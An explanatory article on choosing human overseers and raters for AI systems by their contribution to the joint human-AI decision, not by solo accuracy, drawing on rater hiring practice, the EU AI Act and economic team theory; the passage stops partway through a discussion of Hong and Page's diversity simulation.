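# Choosing human overseers for the joint human-AI system, not for solo skill

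## What does it mean to choose an overseer for the joint system?

Human oversight of AI means having people judge, correct or approve what an AI system produces or does, both while developers train it and once organisations use it. An overseer is anyone who does this work, and a rater is an overseer who labels or compares AI outputs. Whoever hires overseers usually compares candidates by their solo accuracy, which is how often their judgement is right when they work without the AI. But an overseer's judgement seldom takes effect by itself. It enters a joint system, made up of the human, the AI and the rule that combines their judgements into one decision. A person can judge very well alone and still add nothing to that system, for instance because they are right only where the AI was already right.

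No single field studies the choice of overseers in these terms, so the evidence comes from several literatures that rarely cite each other. Economists have a formal theory of teams, meaning decision-makers who share one objective but hold different information. Reward learning, a branch of machine learning, develops methods for inferring what people want from their choices, comparisons or corrections. Other researchers run experiments that measure how many errors people make when working with AI advice. Some of the resulting claims are theorems about idealised teams, some are measurements on a single task, and many extend a result from a related setting and may not hold here. One attempt to connect these literatures is a 2026 framework by Cleotilde Gonzalez and co-workers, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*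 summarises. It lists team composition and training among the conditions for complementarity, in which the joint system does better than either the human or the AI alone.

### What overseers do

Comparison is the best documented kind of oversight. The developer of a language model has it write several answers to one request, asks raters which is best, and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model then scores the language model's answers during further training. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of public documents on six families of language models, describes how the details differ. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model trained on human ratings to follow instructions, raters saw between four and nine answers at a time, scored each from 1 to 7 and then ranked them. Anthropic's raters in the same year chatted with a model and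 at each turn picked one of two replies to continue with; in a separate exercise, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. Meta's raters for Llama 2 wrote the prompts themselves and produced about 1.4 million comparisons. In such a system, each comparison affects the language model only through what the reward model learns from it.

Raters also check facts, sometimes with an AI's own verdict in front of them, an arrangement that experiments on fact-checking have put to the test. And once a system is in use, overseers approve actions: a loan officer accepts or overrides a credit score, or an engineer allows or blocks the next step of an AI agent. The rule in these settings may give the overseer the last word on everything. Or it may send the overseer only the deferred cases, those that the AI passes to a human, usually because its confidence is low. (Confidence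 here is a number that the system attaches to its answer, and ideally it equals the chance that the answer is right.)

### How organisations pick them now

Many recruiters start with credentials. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, the vendor generally looked for people with at least a bachelor's degree, and its technical pool also needed an engineering education and hands-on coding experience. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models judge the quality of charts, required a degree, at least 100 approved projects on the crowdsourcing platform, and an approval rate of 97% or more. An approval rate reflects how often earlier clients accepted someone's work, so it is probably a better sign of diligence than of insight.

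Other projects set an exam. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark on social norms in physical situations, paid 350 candidates a dollar each to take a qualification task, and about a third passed. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of videos that explain scientific papers, asked candidates ten background questions per paper and told them not to use a language model, search engine or notes. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked their answers against a key. The ban made sense there because the researchers needed to know what the candidates themselves understood, but an exam like this for hiring overseers would measure only solo accuracy.

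*PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, shows how a laboratory can combine these steps. The consortium that built the models began collecting preference ratings in September 2024 from its own members and from outside annotators, hired through a company after a competitive tender. NASK, a Polish research institute, prepared a qualification procedure with several structured subtasks. Only candidates whose agreement with expert labels met the project's thresholds went on to live annotation, where they ranked responses against each other and scored single responses from 1 to 5. According to *PLLuM*, this process helped produce high agreement among annotators. That is to be expected, since the filter admits people who judge like the experts and therefore like one another. It cannot show whether a rejected candidate would have contributed something the expert labels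 lacked.

Agreement with reference labels has been a hiring test since at least *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022, the InstructGPT paper). OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers, some of them sensitive, and measured how often each candidate flagged the same items and preferred the same answers. They also scored sample answers that the candidates had written. They used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, and hired about 40 contractors. The researchers also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, because they wanted a team that could collectively cover a broad range. Unlike the agreement scores, the replies could indicate what a candidate would add to the existing team, but they were self-assessments, and the researchers made the final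 choice subjectively.

Chalkidis reports that Anthropic's 2022 project selected the most prolific crowdworkers and did not filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality, in the hope of getting more diverse data. The leading companies' current practices are hard to establish because almost all the available detail is in documents from 2022 and 2023, and later reports contain very little about hiring.

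In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. They found the annotators' expertise reported for 86.5% of the tasks, but any mention of training for only 18.7%. They note that training may have taken place without being reported. Their checklist has 26 items on recruitment, pay, agreement, quality control and other topics, but none of its headings concerns what an annotator adds to a model's judgement. Since the checklist is based on what papers in the field might be expected to report, this omission is a fair indication that researchers rarely consider the question.

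### What European law will require

Under *Article 26* of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses a system the Act classes as high-risk must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. *Article 14* requires the system to enable these people to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. Policing and border control are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

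As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, set the start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

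The Act is closer to a joint criterion than a degree requirement is, because the overseer has to understand the limitations of the particular AI system, since nobody can understand those of AI systems in general. But it gives no measure of competence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) anticipates tests that range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a specific context. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has had adequate training and knows about the tendency to overtrust. An organisation could tick both boxes for someone whose presence never improves an outcome, and only an experiment would reveal this.

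### Joint contribution

The alternative criterion is joint contribution, which is the joint system's result with a given overseer minus its result without that overseer. An invented example shows how much this can differ from solo accuracy.

Suppose an AI system has to decide 100 cases. It has high confidence in 80 of its decisions, all of which are right, and low confidence in the other 20, of which 10 are right, so it scores 90 alone. Two people apply to oversee it. Overseer A also scores 90 alone, getting all of the 80 right and 10 of the 20. Overseer B scores only 75 alone, getting 59 of the 80 right but 16 of the 20. The organisation lets the AI decide the 80 high-confidence cases and sends the other 20 to the human overseer.

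| | AI alone | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 sure cases | 80 | 80 | 59 |
| Right on the 20 unsure cases | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Solo score | 90 | 90 | 75 |
| Joint score (human decides the unsure cases) | – | 80 + 10 = 90 | 80 + 16 = 96 |
| Joint contribution | – | 0 | +6 |

A test on a fair sample of all 100 cases would pick A by a wide margin, but A's lead over B comes entirely from cases that never reach a human. A adds nothing to the joint system, so the organisation could save A's salary. With B, the joint system shows complementarity, because it scores 96, higher than the AI alone (90) or B alone (75).

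Whether B is the better overseer depends on the AI and the rule, because a person's joint contribution changes when either of them changes. If the human had the last word on all 100 cases and ignored the AI, the joint score would equal the solo score, and B would lower the result by 15 while A would still leave it at 90. If the developer instead released a new version that got 17 of the 20 hard cases right but still passed them on, the AI alone would score 97, and B, who gets 16 of them right, would lower the result by one. Someone who hires for joint contribution may therefore have to test again after every update, and that expense is one reason a cheap solo test remains appealing.

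The example also assumes that the AI is never wrong when it is confident, but real systems make confident mistakes. If 5 of the 80 confident answers were wrong, all 5 would go uncaught under either overseer, because neither would see them. An organisation worried about such errors would want the overseer to check some of the confident cases too, and B's 21 misses could do damage there.

Working out B's contribution also requires correct answers to the 20 hard cases, which are likely to be the cases where reference labels are hardest to get. And the example proves only that the two criteria can rank people differently. People who judge well overall may usually judge well on the hard cases too, in which case the solo test would do little harm. Finding out how often the two rankings differ requires measurement.

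### Is the most accurate AI the best teammate?

Computer scientists have asked the mirror question, about the machine. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, answer no, and compare the matter to tennis, where the top-ranked player need not make the best doubles partner. In their model a classifier recommends a decision and attaches a confidence *c*. The person either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one loses *k*, and solving costs an extra λ in effort. If the person is right with probability *a* when solving, the expected payoffs are

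- accept: *c* − (1 − *c*)*k*
- solve: *a* − (1 − *a*)*k* − λ

and accepting is at least as good whenever *c* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + *k*). For a person who is always right (*a* = 1), with *k* = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. Below it the person ignores the recommendation, so the AI's accuracy there counts for nothing. A developer can therefore help the team by giving up accuracy on the uncertain cases, if this buys more answers that are both confident and right.

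Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximize the team's expected payoff and compared them with classifiers from standard training. On hospital records, where the task was to predict deaths, the simpler of their two model types lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy while the expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But expected payoff is calculated as if the classifier's confidence were accurate. The payoff that the decisions actually earned fell from 0.80 to 0.765, and it fell on all four real datasets with both model types. It rose clearly only on an artificial dataset that followed the paper's illustration of the effect. No people took part, and the researchers used the formula above in place of a human. The work shows that the most accurate AI can be the worse teammate, but it provides little evidence of how common this is.

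The model has a more basic limit for choosing people, because it assumes that a person's accuracy, *a*, is the same on every case. If that were true and the confidence scores were reliable, a person with higher solo accuracy would never be a worse partner, and a recruiter would need only a solo test. The model does not cover overseers A and B, because each is better on some kinds of case than on others, and B is good at the kinds the AI hands over.

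## How should team members act and communicate when each knows something different?

Overseer B, who scores only 75 alone, is worth more to the joint system than A because B is often right where the AI is unsure. Team theory studies how a group should use such differences in knowledge. The economist Jacob Marschak began it with *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) and developed it with Roy Radner in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). People in an organisation usually differ in their goals as well as their knowledge, as Ui notes in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (2008), but team theory assumes a shared goal. Its founders had firms in mind rather than AI, so applying it to overseers is an inference, though a fairly direct one where the human and the AI share a goal.

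### The model

A team problem has four parts:

- a **state of the world**, ω, which no member fully knows but whose probabilities they all know;
- an **observation**, yᵢ, for each member *i* (the **information structure** describes who observes what);
- a **decision rule**, γᵢ, for each member, which fixes an action aᵢ = γᵢ(yᵢ) for everything the member might observe;
- a **payoff**, u(a₁, …, aₙ, ω), which is a single number for the whole team.

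The team looks for the rules with the highest expected payoff. In a bank, for instance, the state might be whether an applicant will repay a loan. The AI observes the application file, a loan officer observes the interview, and the payoff is the bank's profit. The members settle on their rules before they observe anything, so each knows how the others would respond to any given observation, but not what the others will observe.

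More information can never hurt a team that chooses its rules well, because members can always ignore it. Ui points out that it can hurt when people have different goals. A coin toss that everybody can see does not help a team, at least when no member's action affects what another observes. The toss only picks which set of rules to use, and on average that cannot do better than always using the best set.

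### When no member can improve the result alone

A set of rules is *team-optimal* if no other set has a higher expected payoff. It is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can raise the expected payoff by changing only their own rule. Yüksel and Saldi (2017) define both terms in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions* and treat a person-by-person optimum as the team version of a Nash equilibrium.

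Every team-optimal set of rules is also person-by-person optimal, since otherwise one member could improve the set by changing their own rule. The reverse is not always true. Suppose two colleagues have to meet but cannot phone each other. Meeting at the café is worth 2 to them, meeting at the station is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. If both plan to go to the station, neither can do better by switching to the café alone, because they would then miss each other. An overseer and an AI could get stuck in the same way. If the AI flags only the kinds of error that its overseer looks for, and the overseer looks only at what the AI flags, then neither has a reason to change, even if a different division of labour would catch more errors.

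*Team Decision Problems* gives conditions under which a person-by-person optimum is certain to be the best the team can do. It is listed as a 1955 discussion paper by Radner and Marschak and appeared in a journal in 1962, but later writers credit the result to Radner alone and call it Radner's theorem. The theorem applies to teams in which no member's action affects what another observes. If the payoff is concave and smooth in the actions, and some technical conditions keep the expected values finite, then any person-by-person optimum is team-optimal.

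A payoff is concave if the average of two plans always has a payoff at least as high as the average of their two payoffs. Its graph is a dome without a second, lower peak. At a person-by-person optimum, the slope is zero in the direction of each member's own rule. If the surface is smooth, the slope in any combined direction is a sum of these slopes, so it is also zero, and a concave function that is flat at a point has its maximum there. Smoothness matters because a roof with a sharp, sloping ridge is also concave. From a point on the ridge, a step north and a step east may both lead down, while a step north-east, along the ridge, leads up.

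The theorem is strongest for quadratic payoffs, which contain only squares and products of the actions and terms proportional to a single action. Suppose such a payoff is strictly concave, the coefficients on its squares and products are the same in every state, and all the random quantities are jointly Gaussian (a joint bell curve). Then exactly one set of rules is optimal, and every rule in it is linear, meaning that each member multiplies what they see by a fixed number and perhaps adds a constant.

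*Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization* (Gattami, 2012) gives a short proof that linear rules are optimal when the payoff is quadratic and the variables are jointly Gaussian. With a quadratic payoff, the team's loss from incomplete information is a squared distance between the actions it takes and the actions it would take if everyone knew everything. The linear rules that minimize this distance leave each member with an error that, once weighted by its effect on the payoff, is uncorrelated with the member's observation. For jointly Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent, so the observation contains no further information about the error that a nonlinear rule could use to reduce it.

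### A worked example

Two managers run branches of the same shop and order stock from a shared warehouse. Let mᵢ be the amount by which demand at branch *i* exceeds its normal level, and aᵢ the amount by which manager *i* raises the usual order. (Both can be negative.) The firm's payoff is

2(a₁m₁ + a₂m₂) − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂

Without the last term, each branch would do best with aᵢ = mᵢ, an order that matches demand. The last term makes the orders interact. If *q* is positive, the firm loses money when both managers raise their orders, because the warehouse is overloaded, or when both cut them, because it stands idle. m₁ and m₂ are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation *r*, and manager *i* sees only mᵢ. The payoff is strictly concave when *q* is between −1 and 1, so Radner's theorem applies and it is enough to find a person-by-person optimum.

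Start with manager 1, and take manager 2's rule as fixed. Once manager 1 has seen m₁, the part of the expected payoff that depends on a₁ is

2a₁m₁ − a₁² − 2q·a₁·E[a₂ | m₁]

where E[a₂ | m₁] is the order that manager 1 expects from manager 2, given m₁. Setting the derivative with respect to a₁ to zero gives

a₁ = m₁ − q·E[a₂ | m₁]

Manager 1 should order what local demand calls for, minus an allowance for what the other branch is probably ordering. The theorem says that the optimal rules are linear, so try aᵢ = b·mᵢ for both managers. For Gaussian variables with variance 1, E[m₂ | m₁] = r·m₁. The condition then becomes b = 1 − qrb, which gives the team rule

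aᵢ = mᵢ / (1 + qr)

Because each mᵢ² averages 1 and m₁m₂ averages *r*, the rule aᵢ = b·mᵢ has an expected payoff of 4b − 2b²(1 + qr), which is 2/(1 + qr) at the optimal b. Ui derives the same rule for a broader class of two-member problems.

When q = 0.5 and r = 0.9, orders clash and demand at the two branches tends to rise and fall together. If both managers use the solo rule, aᵢ = mᵢ, the firm earns 2(1 − qr) = 1.10. If both follow the team rule and scale their orders down to about 69% of local demand, it earns 1.38. The gain comes entirely from each manager allowing for what the other is likely to do, since neither has learned anything new or become a better judge of local demand.

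The managers can also reach the team rule one step at a time. If manager 2 keeps the solo rule and manager 1 chooses the best response to it, manager 1 orders 0.55·m₁ and the payoff rises from 1.10 to 1.30. If manager 2 then responds in the same way, the payoff rises to 1.36, and further rounds move it towards 1.38. Adapting only one member therefore achieves nearly three quarters of the possible gain, which is encouraging for an organisation that can train its overseers but cannot change the AI. However, the calculation assumes that manager 1 knows *q*, *r* and manager 2's rule, and overseers rarely know this much about an AI.

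Using the solo rule can also make members too cautious. In an example from Gattami, two members try to track the same unknown quantity *x*, each with an independent noisy measurement. With full information, each would choose *x*/3. Each member's best estimate of *x* is half their own measurement, so the natural rule is to choose a sixth of the measurement. That rule gives the team a loss of 0.611, while the best team rule, choosing a fifth, gives 0.600. The natural rule has each member act as if the other shared their estimate. But the other's measurement is noisy too, so a member who sees a high value should expect the other to see a lower one and do less, which leaves more for the first member to do. The difference in loss is small here, but it shows that a team cannot simply find each member's best estimate and plug it into the full-information plan.

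### What a message is worth

Now let the managers phone each other before ordering. With both values of m known, the best orders solve a₁ + q·a₂ = m₁ and a₂ + q·a₁ = m₂, so that

a₁ = (m₁ − q·m₂) / (1 − q²)

and likewise for a₂. The expected payoff is 2(1 − qr)/(1 − q²). If only manager 1 reports, so that manager 2 knows both numbers and manager 1 only m₁, the same method gives 1 + (1 − qr)²/(1 − q²). The table compares these arrangements at q = 0.5. In its first row, manager 2 is absent and a₂ stays at 0.

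| Expected payoff at q = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 without manager 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both managers, solo rule | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Both managers, team rule | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| Manager 1 reports to manager 2 | 1.40 | 2.33 |
| Both know everything | 1.47 | 2.67 |

When the branches have similar demand (r = 0.9), full sharing adds only 0.09 to the team rule, because each manager can already guess most of what the other would report. When demand at one branch tells a manager nothing about demand at the other (r = 0), sharing adds 0.67. In general the gain from full sharing is

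2q²(1 − r²) / ((1 − q²)(1 + qr))

The gain from sharing disappears when *r* is 1 or −1, since each manager can then work out the other's number exactly. Communication is therefore worth most when members know different things. For *q* = 0.5, the gain peaks at 0.71, when *r* is about −0.27 rather than exactly 0. The gain also disappears when *q* is 0, however different the members' knowledge is, because nothing a manager learns about the other branch would then change the right order.

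The first row of the table matters most for choosing overseers, because subtracting it from the other rows gives manager 2's joint contribution. Manager 2 performs perfectly when tested alone, because they know local demand exactly and order the right amount for their own branch. Yet their joint contribution at q = 0.5 ranges from 0.10, when they use the solo rule and see nearly the same thing as manager 1, to 1.67, when they see something unrelated and both managers share everything. It is negative at q = 0.8 and r = 0.9, where two managers who use the solo rule earn 0.56 between them, less than manager 1 earns without a colleague. By analogy, an overseer whose judgements the AI could mostly predict has little to tell it, and can do harm by acting on information that the AI has already used.

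Less overlap is not always better, however. Suppose two members try to judge the same quantity and are equally accurate. They might share a single source, and so make the same errors, or use separate sources with independent errors. Ui attributes the answer to Jacques Crémer, who showed in 1990 that a team that cannot communicate does better with a shared source if its members' actions reinforce each other, and with separate sources if the actions get in each other's way. In a version where the quantity and the errors all have variance 1, the team earns 0.80 with separate sources and 0.67 with a shared one at q = 0.5. At q = −0.5, where similar actions earn a bonus, it earns 1.33 with separate sources and 2.00 with a shared one. If two overseers must both approve an action before it goes ahead, for example, a shared misunderstanding may cost less than constant disagreement. (The economist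 Andrea Prat extended this result to the question of whether a team should consist of similar people.)

The value of sharing information also depends on the size of the team. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, studied a firm with many production processes, each with its own manager, and a central manager who distributes resources using full information. They found that in a large team, giving process managers full information, instead of information about only their own process, can be worth almost nothing. This is probably because chance differences average out over many processes, so each manager can predict what the others would have reported. Letting thousands of raters confer might likewise achieve little, although the result is about dividing up resources and may not apply to rating.

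### When an action is also a message

In the warehouse example, neither order changes what the other manager sees. An overseer's actions usually do affect what the AI sees, since the AI observes a correction or a rating and responds to it. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed how much this can change, with a problem that has only two members and keeps the quadratic payoff and the Gaussian variables. Başar, in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, a tutorial from 2008, presents it in roughly this form:

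1. Chance picks a number *x* from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 10. Member 1 sees it exactly.
2. Member 1 moves the number to a new position, u₀, at a cost of 0.1·(u₀ − x)².
3. Member 2 sees the new position only through noise, as y = u₀ + w, where *w* has variance 1.
4. Member 2 guesses the new position. The guess, u₁, costs the team (u₁ − u₀)².

The team wants the lowest expected total cost. Member 1 could leave the number where it is, which has no initial cost but makes member 2's guess hard. The expected total cost is then 0.909. If member 1 instead always moves the number to zero, member 2 can guess zero and always be right, but the moves have an average cost of 1.00. Linear rules lie between these extremes. The best one shrinks *x* to about 11% of its value and has an expected cost of 0.900, only slightly lower than leaving the number alone.

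A rule with a jump does much better. Başar has member 1 again shrink *x* to 11%, but then add 2 if *x* was positive and subtract 2 if it was negative. Most numbers end up close to 2.3 or −2.3. The noise is typically about 1, so member 2 can usually tell which cluster the number is in, and guesses accordingly. The expected cost falls to 0.520. By changing the number, member 1 now also tells member 2 roughly where it is. No linear rule can produce two clusters, because shrinking a bell curve only makes it narrower.

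Radner's theorem does not apply here because member 1's action affects what member 2 observes, which destroys concavity. (For a cost to be minimized, the corresponding property is convexity, which means that the average of two plans never has a higher cost than the average of their two costs.) Even among linear rules, shrinking *x* to 11% and shrinking it to 89% both give a cost of 0.900, but the rule halfway between them, which shrinks *x* to 50%, gives a cost of 0.964. Because the cost has two separate low points, a pair of rules that neither member can improve alone may be at a low point that isn't the lowest.

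Linear rules are still best in some teams whose members influence what others see. Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu found an important case in the early 1970s, the *partially nested* information structure, which Aziz and Pakniyat (2012) explain in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*. In this structure, whenever one member's action affects what a second member observes, the second member also knows everything the first one knew. The second member can then use the first one's rule to work out the action and subtract its effect from the observation. What is left depends only on chance, as in Radner's setting, so with a quadratic payoff and Gaussian variables the best rules are again linear. A chain of command has this structure if each level knows everything that the levels above it knew. In Witsenhausen's problem, member 2 can't subtract the effect of member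 1's action because member 2 never learns *x*.

Başar adds that the payoff matters. Suppose member 2 has to guess the original number *x* instead of its new position, and member 1 is penalised for the size of u₀ instead of for the distance moved. Linear rules are now optimal, even though member 2 still does not know what member 1 saw. Unlike the original cost, the cost in this variant contains no product of the two members' actions. Linear rules are also optimal if member 1 is an opponent who tries to maximise the total, with the cost of moving subtracted. Başar remarks that conflict is in this respect easier to analyse than cooperation.

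How much a team can lose by sticking to linear rules depends on the variance and the moving cost. With a variance of 80 and a moving cost of 0.01, Başar's best linear rule has a total cost of 0.792, while a rule with a jump has a total cost of 0.331. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) describes work in which Mitter and Sahai showed that rules that sort *x* into several clusters can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. On the version that researchers use as a benchmark, the best linear rule has a cost of 0.96. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) reduced the lowest known cost for that version from about 0.1671 to 0.1669.

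Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists, but Başar reported in 2008 that nobody had an explicit formula for one. In 2014 researchers announced two equations that describe person-by-person optimal rules, and Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2020) solved them numerically in *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies*. Because the problem is not convex, person-by-person optimality does not prove that the rules are the best possible. Researchers have continued to study when linear rules are good enough, most recently in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026).

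Witsenhausen's problem suggests that an overseer's most accurate response may not be the most useful one. A mediocre score for a mediocre answer is accurate, but an AI that learns from noisy scores may learn more from a rater who scores borderline answers clearly high or low. The AI has to know the rater's rule, or it will take the exaggerated scores at face value and learn the wrong thing. Human actions also convey information in assistance games, where the AI has to infer a shared goal from what the human does.

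### How hard it is to find the best rules

Witsenhausen's problem is difficult even though it has only two members who act once each. John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved in the 1980s that the general team problem is NP-hard, as Lall notes in *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, so a fast method for solving every team problem would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found one. This is true even when the team has only two members, each has finitely many observations and actions, and neither affects what the other sees.

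Part of the difficulty is the number of possible rules. A member who might see any of 20 things, and has two possible actions for each, has about a million possible rules, and two such members have about a trillion pairs. A large number of rules does not by itself make the problem hard, since in Radner's setting a little algebra finds the best of infinitely many. But without concavity or some other helpful structure, there may be no good shortcut.

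Planning over several steps is harder still. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in the early 2000s that decentralised planning is NEXP-complete. In the problems they studied, two or more members act repeatedly, their actions change the state of the world, and each member sees only part of what happens. Each member therefore needs a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations they could have made so far. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, five steps allow 62 such sequences, and so more than four billion billion rules for one member. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Whether NP-hard problems have fast solutions depends on whether P equals NP, which is still unknown, but it has been proved that no polynomial-time algorithm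 can solve every case of a NEXP-complete problem.

These results rule out a program that could take any description of a human, an AI and their task and return the best rules for both within a reasonable time. They concern the worst case, so it may still be possible to solve a particular small or well-structured problem, or to improve the rules gradually. If no action affects what others see and the AI's rule is fixed, the overseer's best response is easy to compute from a table of probabilities and payoffs, by comparing the possible actions separately for each observation. The AI can then adapt to the overseer's new rule, and the two can keep taking turns. If there are finitely many rules and the members change theirs only when that raises the payoff, this process must stop at a person-by-person optimum. Without concavity, that optimum may not be the best pair of rules, as when both members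 go to the station instead of the café.

Management experience does not seem to be a good substitute for calculation. In *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, an early test of whether people behave as the theory recommends, sixty business and government executives designed an information system for a hypothetical sugar plantation. Few of them calculated anything. Ten percent recommended the optimal design, and the others made inefficient and sometimes contradictory recommendations. Because the executives only designed a system on paper, the study is weak evidence of how well people adapt to a partner they work with every day.

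Evaluating a given set of rules is much easier than finding the best set. When each member acts once and the probabilities are known, an organisation can evaluate the rules with a sum over the possible states and observations. When the probabilities are unknown, it can try the rules out and record the results. An organisation that cannot work out the best rules for each candidate overseer can still compare candidates under the rules it already uses. The comparison may favour the wrong person, though, if a candidate who does badly under the current rules would have done best under different ones.

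## Can tests taken alone pick the right people for a team?

Trying out whole teams is slow, and employers usually have to choose among applicants who have never worked together. Most therefore test people one at a time and hire the highest scorers. Whether this produces a good team depends on how the team combines its members' work. An ordinary ability test is ideal for some teams but poor for others, and computer scientists have proved that for certain teams no test of individuals can work.

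### Similar people or different people?

*How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?* (Prat, 1998) models hiring with team theory. A manager has several jobs to fill. Each applicant has a type, such as doctor or engineer, which determines what they will observe at work and what they cost to hire. The manager chooses a type and a decision rule for each job to maximize the expected payoff after wages. Members cannot talk between observing and acting. The jobs are interchangeable, so the payoff depends on which actions the members take but not on who takes them. Prat compares this to basketball, where all players may do the same things, unlike football, where only the goalkeeper may handle the ball.

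The answer depends on how the team members' actions interact. Actions are complements (*supermodular*) if doing more of one makes doing more of the other more worthwhile, and substitutes (*submodular*) if it makes it less worthwhile. If the actions are complements in every state of the world, at least one optimal team consists entirely of people of the same type.

For a team of two, the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the first member's rule leads to action *a* and the second member's to action *b*. When actions are complements,

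u(a, b) + u(b, a) ≤ u(a, a) + u(b, b)

Because the jobs are interchangeable, the two terms on the left are equal. The mixed team therefore earns at most the average of two uniform teams, one with two people like the first member and the other with two people like the second. This holds in every state, so it also holds for expected payoffs. The mixed team's wage bill is likewise the average of the uniform teams' wage bills, so at least one uniform team must do at least as well as the mixed team.

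For substitutes the inequality is reversed, so the mixed team earns at least the average of what the two uniform teams earn. But that average may be far below what the better uniform team earns. Prat's proof that some optimal team is mixed also requires that the payoff be concave and that at least two types tie as the best choice for a uniform team. The theorem therefore does not justify hiring a much weaker candidate for the sake of variety.

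People with incomplete information sometimes make mistakes, and hiring people with the same background leads them to make the same mistakes. In one of Prat's examples, two divisions of a firm each make one component of a product. If both overestimate demand, the firm has unsold products, but if only one does, it has spare components that fit nothing. In another, two researchers divide their time between two fields, only one of which is promising, and each extra hour in a field is worth less than the one before. If both rely on the same misleading signal, they both spend too much time on the wrong field. Prat suggests that this difference may explain why armies give their officers a common training while university departments avoid hiring their own graduates, though he did not collect data on either.

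The two branch managers who order from a shared warehouse show the same pattern. Under their team rule, they earn 2/(1 + *qr*), where *r* is the correlation between what they see, and *q* is positive when their orders are substitutes and negative when they are complements.

| Expected payoff | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders clash (q = 0.5) | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Orders reinforce each other (q = −0.5) | 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.64 |

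The analogy with hiring is loose, because *r* describes demand at the branches and the firm cannot change it by hiring different managers. But Crémer's comparison of shared and separate sources gives the same ranking.

### Which case does oversight resemble?

An AI and its overseer do not have interchangeable jobs, so Prat's main theorems do not cover the whole joint system. However, he notes that a football team fits his model if the goalkeeper is already chosen and the manager is picking the other ten players. An organisation can likewise treat the AI as fixed and ask who should fill several identical overseer posts.

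If overseers search for errors the AI has missed, their actions are substitutes, because a second person looking in the same place seldom finds much more. Raters' scores are also substitutes when they are averaged, because if one score is too high, another that is too low makes the average more accurate. This happens more often when the raters do not share their errors. In both cases the theory favours overseers with different information, provided they are about equally good.

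It is less clear whether overseers should make different errors when both must approve an AI agent's action. Suppose each overseer wrongly approves 20% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 20% of useful ones. If the two always make the same errors, together they let through 20% of harmful actions and block 20% of useful ones. If their errors are independent, they let through only 4% of harmful actions but block 36% of useful ones. The gain and the loss are both 16 percentage points, so which pair is better depends on how common harmful and useful actions are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Neither of Prat's theorems applies, because approvals are complements when the action is useful (it needs both) and substitutes when it is harmful (one refusal is enough to block it).

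The right people for a team also depend on the kind of judgement the team has to make. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more when they solved hard technical or mathematical problems. In oversight, scoring the helpfulness of an answer is probably closer to estimating a quantity, and checking a proof is closer to solving a hard technical problem.

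### Do random groups beat the best individuals?

The best-known argument against hiring by score is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and has to choose between the 20 top scorers and 20 people picked at random. They argue that under certain conditions the random group does better, because the top scorers approach problems in similar ways and get stuck in the same places.

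They support this with a simulation in which the problem solvers are short programs that search a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, for the highest value they can find. Each program is a list of three different step lengths from 1 to 12, such as (1, 4, 11). This example checks the point one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same for the point four steps ahead and the point eleven steps ahead. It repeats the list until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each program starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no member can improve the result.

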